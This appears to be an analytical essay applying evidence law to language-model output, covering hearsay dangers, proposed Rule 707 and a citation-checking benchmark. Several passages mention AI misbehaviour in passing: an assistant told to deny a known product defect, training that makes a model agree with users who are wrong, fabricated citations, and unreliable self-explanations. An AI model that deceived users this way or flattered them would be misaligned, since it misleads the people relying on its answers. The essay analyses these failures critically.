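Roth rejects some defendants' argument that the programmer is the real declarant, which would let them keep the output out of court unless the programmer testified. Roth's reason is that someone who builds a machine to report events hasn't witnessed those events. In one case about a blood test, the court noted that the technicians couldn't say independently whether the blood contained drugs, since they had only the machine's data. Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's PhD supervisor, who shaped how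 the expert thinks but isn't the author of the expert's opinion. The case against treating the programmer as the declarant seems even more convincing for language models, whose developers can't know in advance what the model will write about a particular pump.

For Roth, the legal question is whether testing a machine as a source leads to more accurate decisions, and people can answer it without settling what thinking is. This responds to another objection, that a machine can't be credible because it doesn't think. Rule 801 limits declarants to persons, so a language model can't be one, but people can still test its credibility.

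Roth uses the term "black box dangers" for the ways machine output can mislead. Each danger can come from people or from the machine itself. Some of her examples are real and others are imagined.

| Danger | Human cause | Machine cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood by design: the machine gives false information because of its programming or what it has learned | Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during tests | Robots in an experiment learned to suppress information that led other robots to food |
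| Inarticulateness: the output gives the wrong impression | A program reports the "most likely" cause of death, and its designers don't disclose how likely that is | A worn-out battery makes the eights on a digital thermometer look like sixes |
| Analytical error: the machine gets the answer wrong | A software design error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to massive overdoses for six people | A program trained on 300 street encounters learns that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal |

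People can also cause errors when they use a well-designed machine. If someone puts a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct, it will give a misleading temperature for the room. A breath test can overstate how drunk a driver is if the officer doesn't wait long enough after the driver vomits.

Roth wrote before today's chatbots existed, but most of the scheme fits them. A shop could instruct its assistant to deny a known defect, which would be falsehood by human design. Training that rewards answers people like could teach a model to agree with people when they are wrong. The word "probably" in a model's answer is inarticulate if the reader takes it to mean 95% but such answers are right 60% of the time. Fabricated citations are mostly analytical errors.

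Memory fits less well. Roth treats memory loss as a human weakness that machines don't share. But when Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for references, it got titles and first authors right much more often than journal names and numbers. That looks more like a person's patchy memory than a miscalculation, so it seems worth checking the details of a reference even if the title is right.

### Conduits, tools and sources

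Not every machine needs this kind of scrutiny. If someone writes in an email that "John ran the red light", the email program only transmits the writer's claim. Roth says the same of tape recorders, text messages and databases that employees fill in. A court may need proof that the message is genuine, but after that the claim depends on the writer's credibility.

Other machines are tools that help a person observe something. A laser can make a fingerprint easier to collect, and a laboratory machine can copy a tiny amount of DNA until there is enough to test. The person who examines the result makes the claim. A machine becomes a source when someone relies on its output being true, as with a clock, a speed camera or DNA-matching software.

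The distinction depends on what people use the output to prove, not on how complicated the machine is. Even the most opaque program isn't a source if someone offers its printout only to show that the printer had ink. Some cases are borderline. Roth mentions Google Voice, which transcribes speech and can be extremely inaccurate when the speaker has a heavy accent. The caller is still making the claim, but the software may have changed it.

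A language model can be a conduit, a tool and a source in the same conversation. It is close to a conduit when it corrects the spelling in someone's letter, but not if it also changes a date. It is a tool when a researcher has it list possibly relevant pages and then reads them. It is a source when the researcher asks it what the pages show and believes the answer.

### Context instead of a ban

Roth opposes a hearsay rule for machines that would exclude the output of any system too complex or secretive to question. The existing rule is built around the oath, physical presence and cross-examination, which don't suit machines. Courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are so unreliable, and a ban would give up some of the gain in reliability. A ban would also be hard to draft. Google Earth is complex and its code is secret, but it is accurate enough that excluding it from every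 trial would be absurd.

Roth also thinks the hearsay rule works badly for people. It keeps out much relevant evidence, and its exceptions rest largely on tradition, with little empirical support. The excited utterance exception, for example, still relies on a theory that critics attacked almost a century ago. The rule's drafters listed the complaint that it doesn't realistically separate good hearsay from bad. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth adds that the law relies too much on cross-examination even for some witnesses who do appear, such as eyewitnesses who identify a suspect.

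This is a serious objection to borrowing from the hearsay rule at all. If nobody has shown that excluding hearsay makes verdicts more accurate, an AI company has little reason to imitate it. Roth's answer is to keep the concern about credibility and drop the emphasis on exclusion. In her view, the people deciding a case mainly need enough context to judge how far they can trust a source. She proposes several ways to provide it:

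- Before anyone uses a machine, its makers should follow standards for design and testing, and its operators should follow a fixed procedure. California, for instance, requires whoever gives a breath test to watch the driver for at least fifteen minutes beforehand.
- Before a trial, the other side should be able to try the machine with different inputs and see its earlier results. It may also need the source code.
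- Judges should check that the method is reliable and that the software carries it out correctly. The proposed Rule 707 would set a reliability test for some machine output.
- At trial, lawyers should be able to attack the machine's credibility, for example by showing that it gave inconsistent results or that its programmer had a financial interest.
- Judges could warn juries about known weaknesses, or require corroboration for some kinds of output.

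The murder case against Nick Hillary in New York shows why these safeguards might matter. Investigators had a mixture of DNA from under the fingernail of the twelve-year-old victim. In 2014, the creator of the program TrueAllele reported no statistical support for a match with Hillary. A year later, a new district attorney had the data analysed with another program, STRmix, which estimated that Hillary was 300,000 times as likely as a random person to be a contributor. Many courts had accepted both programs as reliable. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't done the required validation studies, and Hillary was acquitted. Roth argues that a corroboration rule would have ended the case before trial, because the two programs gave conflicting results.

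The drafters of the federal rules considered a somewhat similar approach to human hearsay, in which judges would weigh each statement individually and add safeguards. They rejected it because it would have given judges too much discretion and made rulings hard to predict. Outside a courtroom there are no rulings to predict, so these objections matter less.

A more serious problem for chatbots is that users may not read context that would help a juror. Jurors may spend days on a case, with lawyers on each side to explain the weaknesses in the evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pump may spend ten seconds on the answer, with nobody there to argue the other side. Even if Roth is right about trials, this seems a good reason for an AI system to omit some claims, such as citations to cases that a database search can't find.

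### Three origins for a model's claim

Roth's distinctions suggest sorting a language model's claims by what is supposed to support them. The model may repeat something the user told it, relay something from a page it retrieved, or produce a claim that came from neither. The third group includes conclusions the model draws from its material and facts it reproduces from training. In both cases the reader relies on the model itself.

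| Origin of the claim | Whose credibility matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own statement | The user, or whoever told the user | How the user knows it |
| A retrieved page | The page's author, if the model relayed the page correctly | Whether the page supports the claim, then how its author knows it |
| The model's inference or stored knowledge | The model | The premises and the reasoning, or an independent source |

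The wording of an answer rarely shows where a claim came from, just as the pin on the map didn't show its own origin. Abbas and colleagues found that citations don't settle the question either. A better method is to compare each claim with the user's messages and the retrieved pages. If the claim appears in neither, the model supplied it.

This comparison doesn't prove how the model arrived at a claim. A date might appear on a retrieved page even though the model took it from its parameters. Usually that doesn't matter to the reader. If the page supports the date and its author is reliable, the reader can trust the author rather than the model. But someone checking whether the model uses its sources properly would need a test like the one Abbas and colleagues ran.

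It also helps to consider each claim separately, because the claims in one answer can come from different sources. Suppose a driver tells a chatbot that the other driver in an accident was texting and asks it to analyze the accident. The chatbot replies that the other driver was texting, that texting slows reactions, and that this probably caused the crash. The first claim came from the driver, the second may come from a web page, and the third is the model's inference. If the driver was lying, the inference fails too, even if it looks sensible.

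### Turning hearsay into machine output

American courts often say that machine output can't be hearsay, which creates an apparent loophole. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, decided in Tennessee in July 2025, an insurer relied on a report about wind at a property, produced by a system that combined storm models, artificial intelligence, radar data and real-world observations. The policyholder called the report hearsay. The court disagreed, citing a consensus among federal appeals courts that machine-generated data isn't a statement under Rule 801.

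*Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, a post on the law blog Internet Cases about the decision, asks whether someone could exploit this. A party with an inadmissible letter from an absent witness could paste it into a chatbot and ask for a neutral summary of events. The chatbot would generate every word of the summary, so if machine-generated text can never be hearsay, the witness's story could reach the jury.

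The post predicts that this trick wouldn't work, because judges would look at where the content came from and why the party had used AI. If a person supplied the facts, the summary would probably count as a rearranged version of that person's statements. No court in the cases the post discusses has ruled on the trick, but the prediction is persuasive. By Roth's reasoning, the chatbot is a conduit for the witness, however much it changes the style. *Lizarraga-Tirado* doesn't support the trick either. Kozinski stressed that the person who types in coordinates has no part in working out where the pin goes, whereas the person who pastes in the letter has supplied the facts that the summary is supposed to prove.

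Roth describes rules that English law already has for this in criminal cases. If the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information from a person, the output is inadmissible unless someone proves that the information was accurate. If a person makes a statement to get a machine to operate as though the statement were true, the law treats output based on that statement as hearsay.

Cases in which the model adds something are harder. According to the Internet Cases post, output based only on a system's internal rules or statistical patterns may fall outside the hearsay rule. But a language model gets its patterns from text that people wrote. Even so, it would be strange to call every answer hearsay from millions of unknown authors, since nobody treats a doctor's opinion as hearsay from every textbook the doctor has read. A model that reproduces one author's paragraph from memory almost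 word for word, however, is much closer to relaying that author's claim.

People outside court can be misled in the same way, even when nobody intends it. An employee puts a rumour into a prompt, the chatbot turns it into a tidy report, and a colleague takes the report for independent analysis, though the chatbot has only reworded the rumour.

### Three ways to get the pump figure

In the invented example, the assistant reported that "Model K pumps failed in 3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses", but the hospital memo recorded 31 failures in 1,000 uses. The same wrong sentence could have arisen in any of the three ways.

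The user may have supplied the figure. A hospital buyer types it in from memory and asks for a summary for the board, and the assistant repeats it and finds three pages that mention 3.1%. The person to question is the buyer, and asking the assistant about its reasoning would be a waste of time. Did the buyer read the memo, or hear the number in a meeting? How long ago was that, and could they have mixed it up with another figure since? By "failed", do they mean that the pump stopped, or that an alarm went off? Do they have a reason to prefer another manufacturer? These questions cover the four hearsay dangers.

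Or the assistant may have relayed a page whose author wrote 1,200 by mistake. Opening the page would show that the assistant copied it correctly. The next question is how the page's author knew, which leads to the memo. If hospital staff logged every use and every failure as it happened, the memo's figures would be trustworthy for much the same reasons that business records are. They would be much less trustworthy if a manager wrote the memo once, after a complaint, from what colleagues remembered.

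The third possibility is that the assistant worked out the claim itself. One page might give the memo's failure rate of 3.1%, and another might mention that the hospital has now used the pump 1,200 times. Both pages could be right, but the assistant combined them into a claim that appears on neither, that the pump failed in 3.1% of 1,200 uses. That claim is wrong because the 3.1% applies only to the first 1,000 uses. Nobody has said how many failures there were in the other 200. If there were none, the rate would be 31 out of 1,200, or about 2.6%. Someone has to redo the calculation to find the mistake, because checking whether the cited pages exist or whether their writers are honest wouldn't reveal it.

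### Asking the model again

Models are least like witnesses when it comes to questioning. A model isn't under oath and can't go to prison for perjury. Making it appear in court wouldn't help either because, as Roth notes, it would show physical signs of lying only if someone programmed it to. She does see some value in questioning machines that can answer, since a lawyer could clear up an ambiguity, try a hypothetical or press the machine on an inconsistency.

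In some respects a model is easier to question than a person. A user can ask it the same question fifty times in separate conversations. It won't get tired, and if the conversations share no memory, it can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones. If it gives ten different failure rates for the Model K pump, none of them deserves much trust. Fifty identical answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same error every time.

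The user can't easily learn how the model produced its first answer by asking it. Suppose the assistant explains that it took the figure of 1,200 from the second page. The model generates this explanation as new text, in much the same way as the original claim, and it may only be a plausible account of where such a figure would come from. People can also be wrong about their own reasoning, but a witness who saw a shooting at least has some memory of it when testifying. The model may have only the text of its first answer to go on, and the developer may have replaced the model since then.

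The drafters of the federal rules discussed a version of this problem for people. Some lawyers argued that cross-examining a witness at trial can't make up for the lack of cross-examination when the witness made an earlier statement. The drafters found this logic "troublesome", and the amendment that took effect in December 2026 gives the argument even less weight. Discounting it seems reasonable for human witnesses, since the person in court is the one who made the statement. The argument is stronger for a model that no longer has access to whatever led to its answer.

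Changing the input and seeing how the answer changes is often more informative than asking the assistant for an explanation. Roth recommends such experiments for machines in general, and Abbas and colleagues ran one with altered dates. In the pump example, a user could change 1,200 to 1,500 on the second page and see whether the answer changes with it. If it does, the assistant was probably using that page.

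In a later book chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth argues that most of this testing should happen before a case begins. The same software is often used in many cases, so experts can measure its accuracy under many conditions, while questioning it in the courtroom adds little. This is also sensible advice for language models, provided the developer hasn't changed the model since the tests and the test questions resemble the ones people really ask.

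## Testing the system that produced the claim

Judges already examine an expert witness's method before the jury hears the conclusion, because few jurors could spot a bad method behind a claim that a drug causes birth defects or that two bullets came from the same gun. The same reasoning seems to apply to a program that gives the kind of answer an expert would. But the American rule on experts covers witnesses, and since 2023 a committee of judges and lawyers has been trying to decide what to do when a party offers a program's answer without an expert witness.

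### How judges test an expert's method

Rule 702 requires sufficient facts, reliable methods, a reliable application of those methods to the case, and expert knowledge that helps the judge or jury. The rule's text has stated the standard of proof, more likely than not, only since 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury.

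Judges decide whether a method is reliable using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. The Court set no maximum error rate, and judges can weigh the factors differently from case to case.

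For a language model, testing and the error rate are more useful than the other factors, because anyone with access to the system can test it and measure how often it is wrong. Wide acceptance doesn't mean much, since people may accept a chatbot for drafting emails without knowing how well it reports the failure rates of medical pumps. A peer-reviewed paper may describe a version of the model that the developer has since replaced.

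Some state courts still use the older test, which depends only on general acceptance. Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) considered discuss two such cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which judges found no general acceptance of AI-generated evidence. In *Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in New York, a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages figures. The judge asked Copilot on three computers what $250,000 in an investment fund would have grown to, and got three answers between about $948,000 and $951,000. Those differences would hardly matter to an estimate of damages. The expert's failure to remember what he had typed into Copilot or say what sources it had used was probably more serious, because it meant nobody could repeat his check.

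### Proof that a process gives an accurate result

The rules on authentication also contain a test for machines. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". This is odd because authentication normally has nothing to do with accuracy, and Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal the provision for that reason. Daniel Capra, who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee, agreed in October 2025 that it confuses authentication with accuracy, but he advised against repeal because parties might need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

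*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, examines how courts use the provision. It covers federal opinions found in commercial legal databases that were issued between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 and dealt with authentication under Rule 901(b)(9). There were only nineteen, twelve in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. Three came from appeals courts and sixteen from trial courts. The judges considered the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in twelve cases.

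None of the cases involved scales or blood pressure machines. Six involved documents that people had made from electronic data, such as summaries of a vehicle's GPS records. Another six involved data or messages taken directly from a device, and four involved images of a device's contents. The cases also included an electronically signed arbitration agreement and a witness who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail.

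The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the nineteen cases. In the other seventeen, the rule usually came up because the judge or the opposing side mentioned it, and the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible in ten of them. Thirteen opinions mentioned authenticating the item another way, through testimony from a witness who knows about it. According to the essay, repealing the rule might therefore disrupt very little.

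That conclusion is plausible for phones and computers but weaker for Capra's simple devices. If nobody objects to a blood pressure reading, the judge has no reason to write an opinion about it, so a search of written opinions would miss the cases he was worried about. We also can't learn much about how judges would treat a chatbot's answer from nineteen opinions about mostly ordinary electronics.

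Still, some of the judges used the provision to ask about accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi refused to accept data about a UPS truck's movements on certificates alone, because the certificates didn't address the accuracy of the recording system. A Louisiana court considering Google Earth screenshots of a roof relied on the appeals court's discussion in *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the case of the pin on the map.

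The test is easy to pass, however, because evidence can meet the low standard for authentication even if the judge isn't convinced that the process is accurate. Rule 702, by contrast, requires the judge to be convinced that the method is probably reliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

A party can avoid the stricter test by presenting a program's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of someone who presents a face recognition result in court but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the software works. If an expert relied on the same result, the judge would have to examine the software's reliability under Rule 702. Without an expert, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies. The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap, and revised it after public comment.

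| | Draft published in August 2025 | Draft revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness | The same, but only if it is a product of "artificial intelligence" |
| What the party must show | The four conditions of Rule 702 | The same conditions, written out |
| Whether an expert must explain the system | Not stated | Ordinarily yes, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances |
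| Advance notice to the other side | Not stated | Required |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge may accept without proof under Rule 201 |

The committee's explanatory note to the revised draft is more specific than the rule, and lists problems that overlap with Roth's black box dangers, including analytical error, biased data and the use of a program for a purpose its makers didn't intend. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". They should also consider whether the system keeps enough records for someone to reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it.

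Under the note, judges should usually find that a party relying on a system nobody can explain hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and by producing evidence such as validation studies with a low error rate. This exception matters for language models because even their developers can rarely say why a model wrote a particular sentence, so almost no output would qualify if an explanation were essential. Letting good test results make up for a missing explanation seems right, and Welton took a similar view of ShotSpotter, preferring its error rates to its source code.

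### From public comment to a possible shelving

The Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments, PYMNTS reported. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, approved publication on 10 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Two public hearings had been held by the time the comment period closed on 16 February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments.

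On 7 May the Advisory Committee revised the draft but decided not to put it forward. In its report for the Standing Committee's meeting in early June, it recommended no action for now and planned further study with technology experts in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the resulting symposium, scheduled for October, as a chance to evaluate whether the rule is necessary at all.

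The rule now looks unlikely to take effect soon, if ever. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (published by early November 2026) reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives it, the revised draft needs another round of public comment and couldn't take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay. Ontario may move faster. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its own rules in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

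### Is a new rule needed?

The Justice Department opposed the rule. According to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, the department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs.

The first point has some merit. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that rest on technical or specialised knowledge, and a judge could treat a face recognition match as such an opinion. But an officer who reads out a program's answer isn't exactly giving their own opinion. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract that appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

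Commenters disagreed about whether the need is speculative. Furman reports that a few saw no problem yet. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers, who are usually on opposite sides, both criticised the published wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports free enterprise, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is "machine-generated evidence". The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that courts would apply the rule consistently to things like a thermometer reading and a Google Maps result.

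The revised draft excludes the printout by borrowing a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A printer does none of these, but Google Maps predicts when a driver will arrive, so its estimate seems to fall within the definition. Lawyers could still argue about whether that estimate is reliable enough for a judge to accept without proof, so the complaint about consistency has some force even against the new wording.

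Other critics feared that a rule meant to keep out unreliable evidence would let more of it in. The criminal defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), argued that Rule 707 would encourage prosecutors to save money by dropping experts. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers, asked in *LCJ Urges Revision of Proposed Rule 707* for a rule that lists factors such as validation and error rates in its text and under which parties would be expected to bring an expert.

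Roth disagreed that the rule would create a new way to admit machine output without an expert. "On the contrary," she wrote in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, "the status quo already allows this." She is right about the present law, since the Google Earth pin was admitted without an expert. The critics could still be right that an official rule would lead more litigants to offer such evidence without one. The revised draft largely addresses their concern by normally requiring an expert, though it leaves error rates in the note.

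Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence. This would cover the officer who quotes ChatGPT. But the existing hearsay exceptions fit AI models badly, so judges would probably still ask for test results.

### What an error rate covers

The note's advice on validation is also useful outside court, and people can follow it without waiting for Rule 707. Anyone who sees a claim like "95% accurate" on a vendor's website can check whether the system was validated in circumstances similar to their own. For a language model, those circumstances include at least the task, the version of the model and the documents it can open.

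Even a single component's error rate can depend on the task. The searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q rarely made mistakes when it copied from one page but often did when it summarised several, so its error rate for copying can't be used to judge its summaries.

The model version matters too. Anyone who relied on Liu and colleagues' result for the best version of GPT-4o and assumed that GPT-5.1 was at least as good would have underestimated GPT-5.1's share of hallucinated citations by a factor of more than five.

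Access to documents is easier to overlook. Suppose a vendor tests the pump assistant by giving it hospital memos and asking for the failure rates in them. The test measures how well the assistant reads a memo. When a hospital buyer uses the assistant, it may find only web pages that repeat the memo, some of them wrongly, and could accurately copy a wrong number. The vendor's error rate would be correct for the test, but it wouldn't include errors that come from the web pages.

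### How 95% accuracy can hide a 40% error rate

Even a test under the right conditions can mislead if the vendor reports only one number. In this invented test of the pump assistant, people checked 1,000 claims by hand.

| Type of claim | Claims checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one page | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Calculated from several pages | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |

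The vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But if the assistant worked out "3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses" from two pages, that claim belongs in the second row, where the assistant is wrong 40% of the time.

The overall figure is an average, weighted by how common each type of claim is in the test:

overall error rate = (share copied × error rate for copying) + (share calculated × error rate for calculating)

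The overall error rate in the test is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If half of the claims in the buyer's report are calculations, it becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. The rate rises because the buyer asks the assistant to do the hard task more often, not because the assistant has got worse.

The same effect can make a better system look worse. Suppose a competitor's assistant is better at both types of claim, getting 0.8% of copied claims and 30% of calculated claims wrong. If its maker tests it on 500 claims of each type, it makes 154 errors (4 + 150), an overall rate of 15.4%. A buyer who compared 4.9% with 15.4% would choose the worse product.

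Breaking results down by type makes each error rate less certain, because each group contains fewer claims. If a checker finds no errors in 30 calculated claims, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, since a system with that rate would make no errors in 30 claims about one time in twenty. A vendor should report the number of claims checked next to each rate.

No test contains exactly the buyer's question, and a developer may replace the model before anyone finishes testing it, so requiring too close a match would rule out every error rate. "Sufficiently similar" is vague but probably the best wording available, because the differences that matter depend on the task. A new model or the loss of access to the original documents should require a new test, but a new layout for the chat window shouldn't. A buyer who isn't sure can check fifty recent answers of the relevant type by hand.

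Rule 702's standard of proof can also cause confusion. A judge who finds it more likely than not that a method is reliable hasn't found that each result is more likely than not correct. Even if a system's answers are more likely right than wrong, because it is right 60% of the time, few people would call it a reliable way to learn how often a medical pump fails.

A buyer can use an error rate to decide how much checking to do, but not to identify the false claims. At a 1% error rate, a report with 200 copied claims will contain two false ones on average, and someone has to open the sources to find them.

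## Checking that a cited source exists and supports the claim

Someone checking a citation has to confirm that the source is the one the citation names, then read it to see whether it supports the claim. In court, the first task falls under authentication, which has a low standard, while other rules and the lawyers' arguments address the second. Separating the two tasks is also useful for AI-generated citations, because current software is much better at confirming that a source exists than at judging whether it supports a claim.

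### What it takes to authenticate an item

Under Rule 901(a), the rule on authentication, Furman explains that the judge only has to find that a jury could reasonably conclude that an item is genuine. If a secretary testifies that she typed a letter and another witness calls it a forgery, the jury sees the letter and decides whom to believe.

*Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) includes the drafters' notes, which cite critics of a stricter approach. The critics complained of the courts' "attitude of agnosticism" towards documents. They said that people don't behave that way in ordinary life, and that the attitude stopped few forgeries considering how much time and money parties spent proving that genuine documents were genuine.

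A party can meet the standard in many ways. A witness can testify that this is the contract they saw someone sign. For seized drugs, witnesses can account for who held them from the arrest until the trial. A letter can be enough by itself if, for example, it mentions facts that only the supposed writer knew or answers a letter the party has already authenticated. For a public record, the party can show that it came from the office that keeps such records. Some items, including newspapers and product labels, need no outside proof because the drafters thought forgery very unlikely.

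An authentic item can still be untrue or irrelevant. A genuine phone call, for instance, may have nothing to do with the case. The drafters warned that authentication "by no means assures admission", since the hearsay rule or another rule may still exclude the item.

### Looking genuine is no longer evidence

Two of these methods work because forgers usually don't know the private facts that a real letter would mention and can't easily print a convincing newspaper. A language model can easily produce a correctly formatted citation, so the format is no evidence that the case exists. The method for public records works much better for citations. Authenticating a case citation means finding the decision in a court's or publisher's collection.

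The Advisory Committee also worries about deepfakes, AI-made images and recordings that look real. Furman describes a working draft of Rule 901(c) with two steps. Someone who calls an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is harder than satisfying Rule 901(a). The committee is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported dealing with deepfake issues.

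Anyone who wants to rely on an AI-written citation should look it up first, even without a specific reason to suspect it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations were fabricated, and looking one up often takes about a minute. Requiring a reason for suspicion makes sense for videos if fakes are rare and proving that a video is genuine takes a lot of work.

### Five checks in order

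A legal citation contains several facts, and each can be wrong. Liu and colleagues use the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

Their five types of error suggest five checks, which also work for other kinds of source.

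| Check | Access needed for a court decision | Access needed for a paper or web page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | A case database | A library index, or the web address |
| 2. The name and location belong together | The same database | The same index, or the page itself |
| 3. The page number is right | A copy with the publisher's page numbers | The published version of the paper; most web pages have no page numbers |
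| 4. The quotation is exact | The full text | The full text |
| 5. The passage supports the claim | The full text, and enough legal knowledge to understand it | The full text, and some knowledge of the subject |

The first two checks amount to authentication, and together they expose fabricated citations. They come first because they take little effort and because a source must exist before anyone can check what it says. A real source that has been misrepresented passes both. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a court filing that cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, under the correct reference. The filing attributed to the decision a sentence that isn't in it, calling a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable".

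A failed third check shouldn't end the search. If the passage isn't on page 511, it may be on page 514, and the citation needs only a small correction. If it is nowhere in the document, the problem is much more serious. Lawyers also need to know whether a later court has overruled the decision, which free databases such as CourtListener don't show.

### A benchmark with planted errors

To test how well AI can do these checks, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them wrong. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, early enough that AI is unlikely to have written them. The other 300 are the AI-written case summaries that Liu and colleagues had rechecked by hand.

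They planted errors in half of the excerpts:

- To create a non-existent case, they combined an invented series of law reports with random numbers. "133 S. Ct. 1017" became "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183".
- To create a name mismatch, they swapped in the name or the reference of another real case. They made the same change throughout the brief, so that a checker couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions of the case.
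- For a wrong page, they picked an earlier page of the same decision.
- For a misquotation, a model replaced one or two words with synonyms. A dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions".
- For a misrepresentation, a model changed what the brief said the court had decided. One altered excerpt has parole officials acting under the Eighth Amendment, when the original named a statute on the District of Columbia.

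Liu and colleagues then gave 390 of the pieces to five models and asked them to find every false passage. In one version, the models had only the text and what they had learned in training. In the other, they worked as agents, with up to 30 steps per piece to look up citations in CourtListener, read decisions and search the web. Each agent kept a list of citations, quotations and legal points, and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with the model Opus 4.8.

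Recall is the share of the real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right.

| Model | Recall without search | Recall as an agent | Precision without search | Precision as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
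| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | not tested | 76.1% |

All five models found more errors when they could search, but three also became less precise. GPT-5 found the most errors, and Claude Code gave by far the most trustworthy warnings. The two agents' recall varied a lot by type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5 as an agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
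|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates its ability a little, because the planted citations name law reports that don't exist, which a model may recognise as odd without looking anything up. Real fabrications often use a real series, like the false "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" citation to volume 995 of the Federal Reporter. The planted misquotations, however, are subtler than many real ones, since swapping in a synonym leaves the meaning almost intact. Overall, Liu and colleagues consider real checking at least as hard as the benchmark.

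Checking citations also takes a lot of work. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt has only two citations. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and on many of them it repeated a search that had already failed instead of concluding that the citation was false. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, and checking them all at GPT-5's average pace would take over 4,000 steps.

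### What a warning is worth when errors are rare

Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single number, the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

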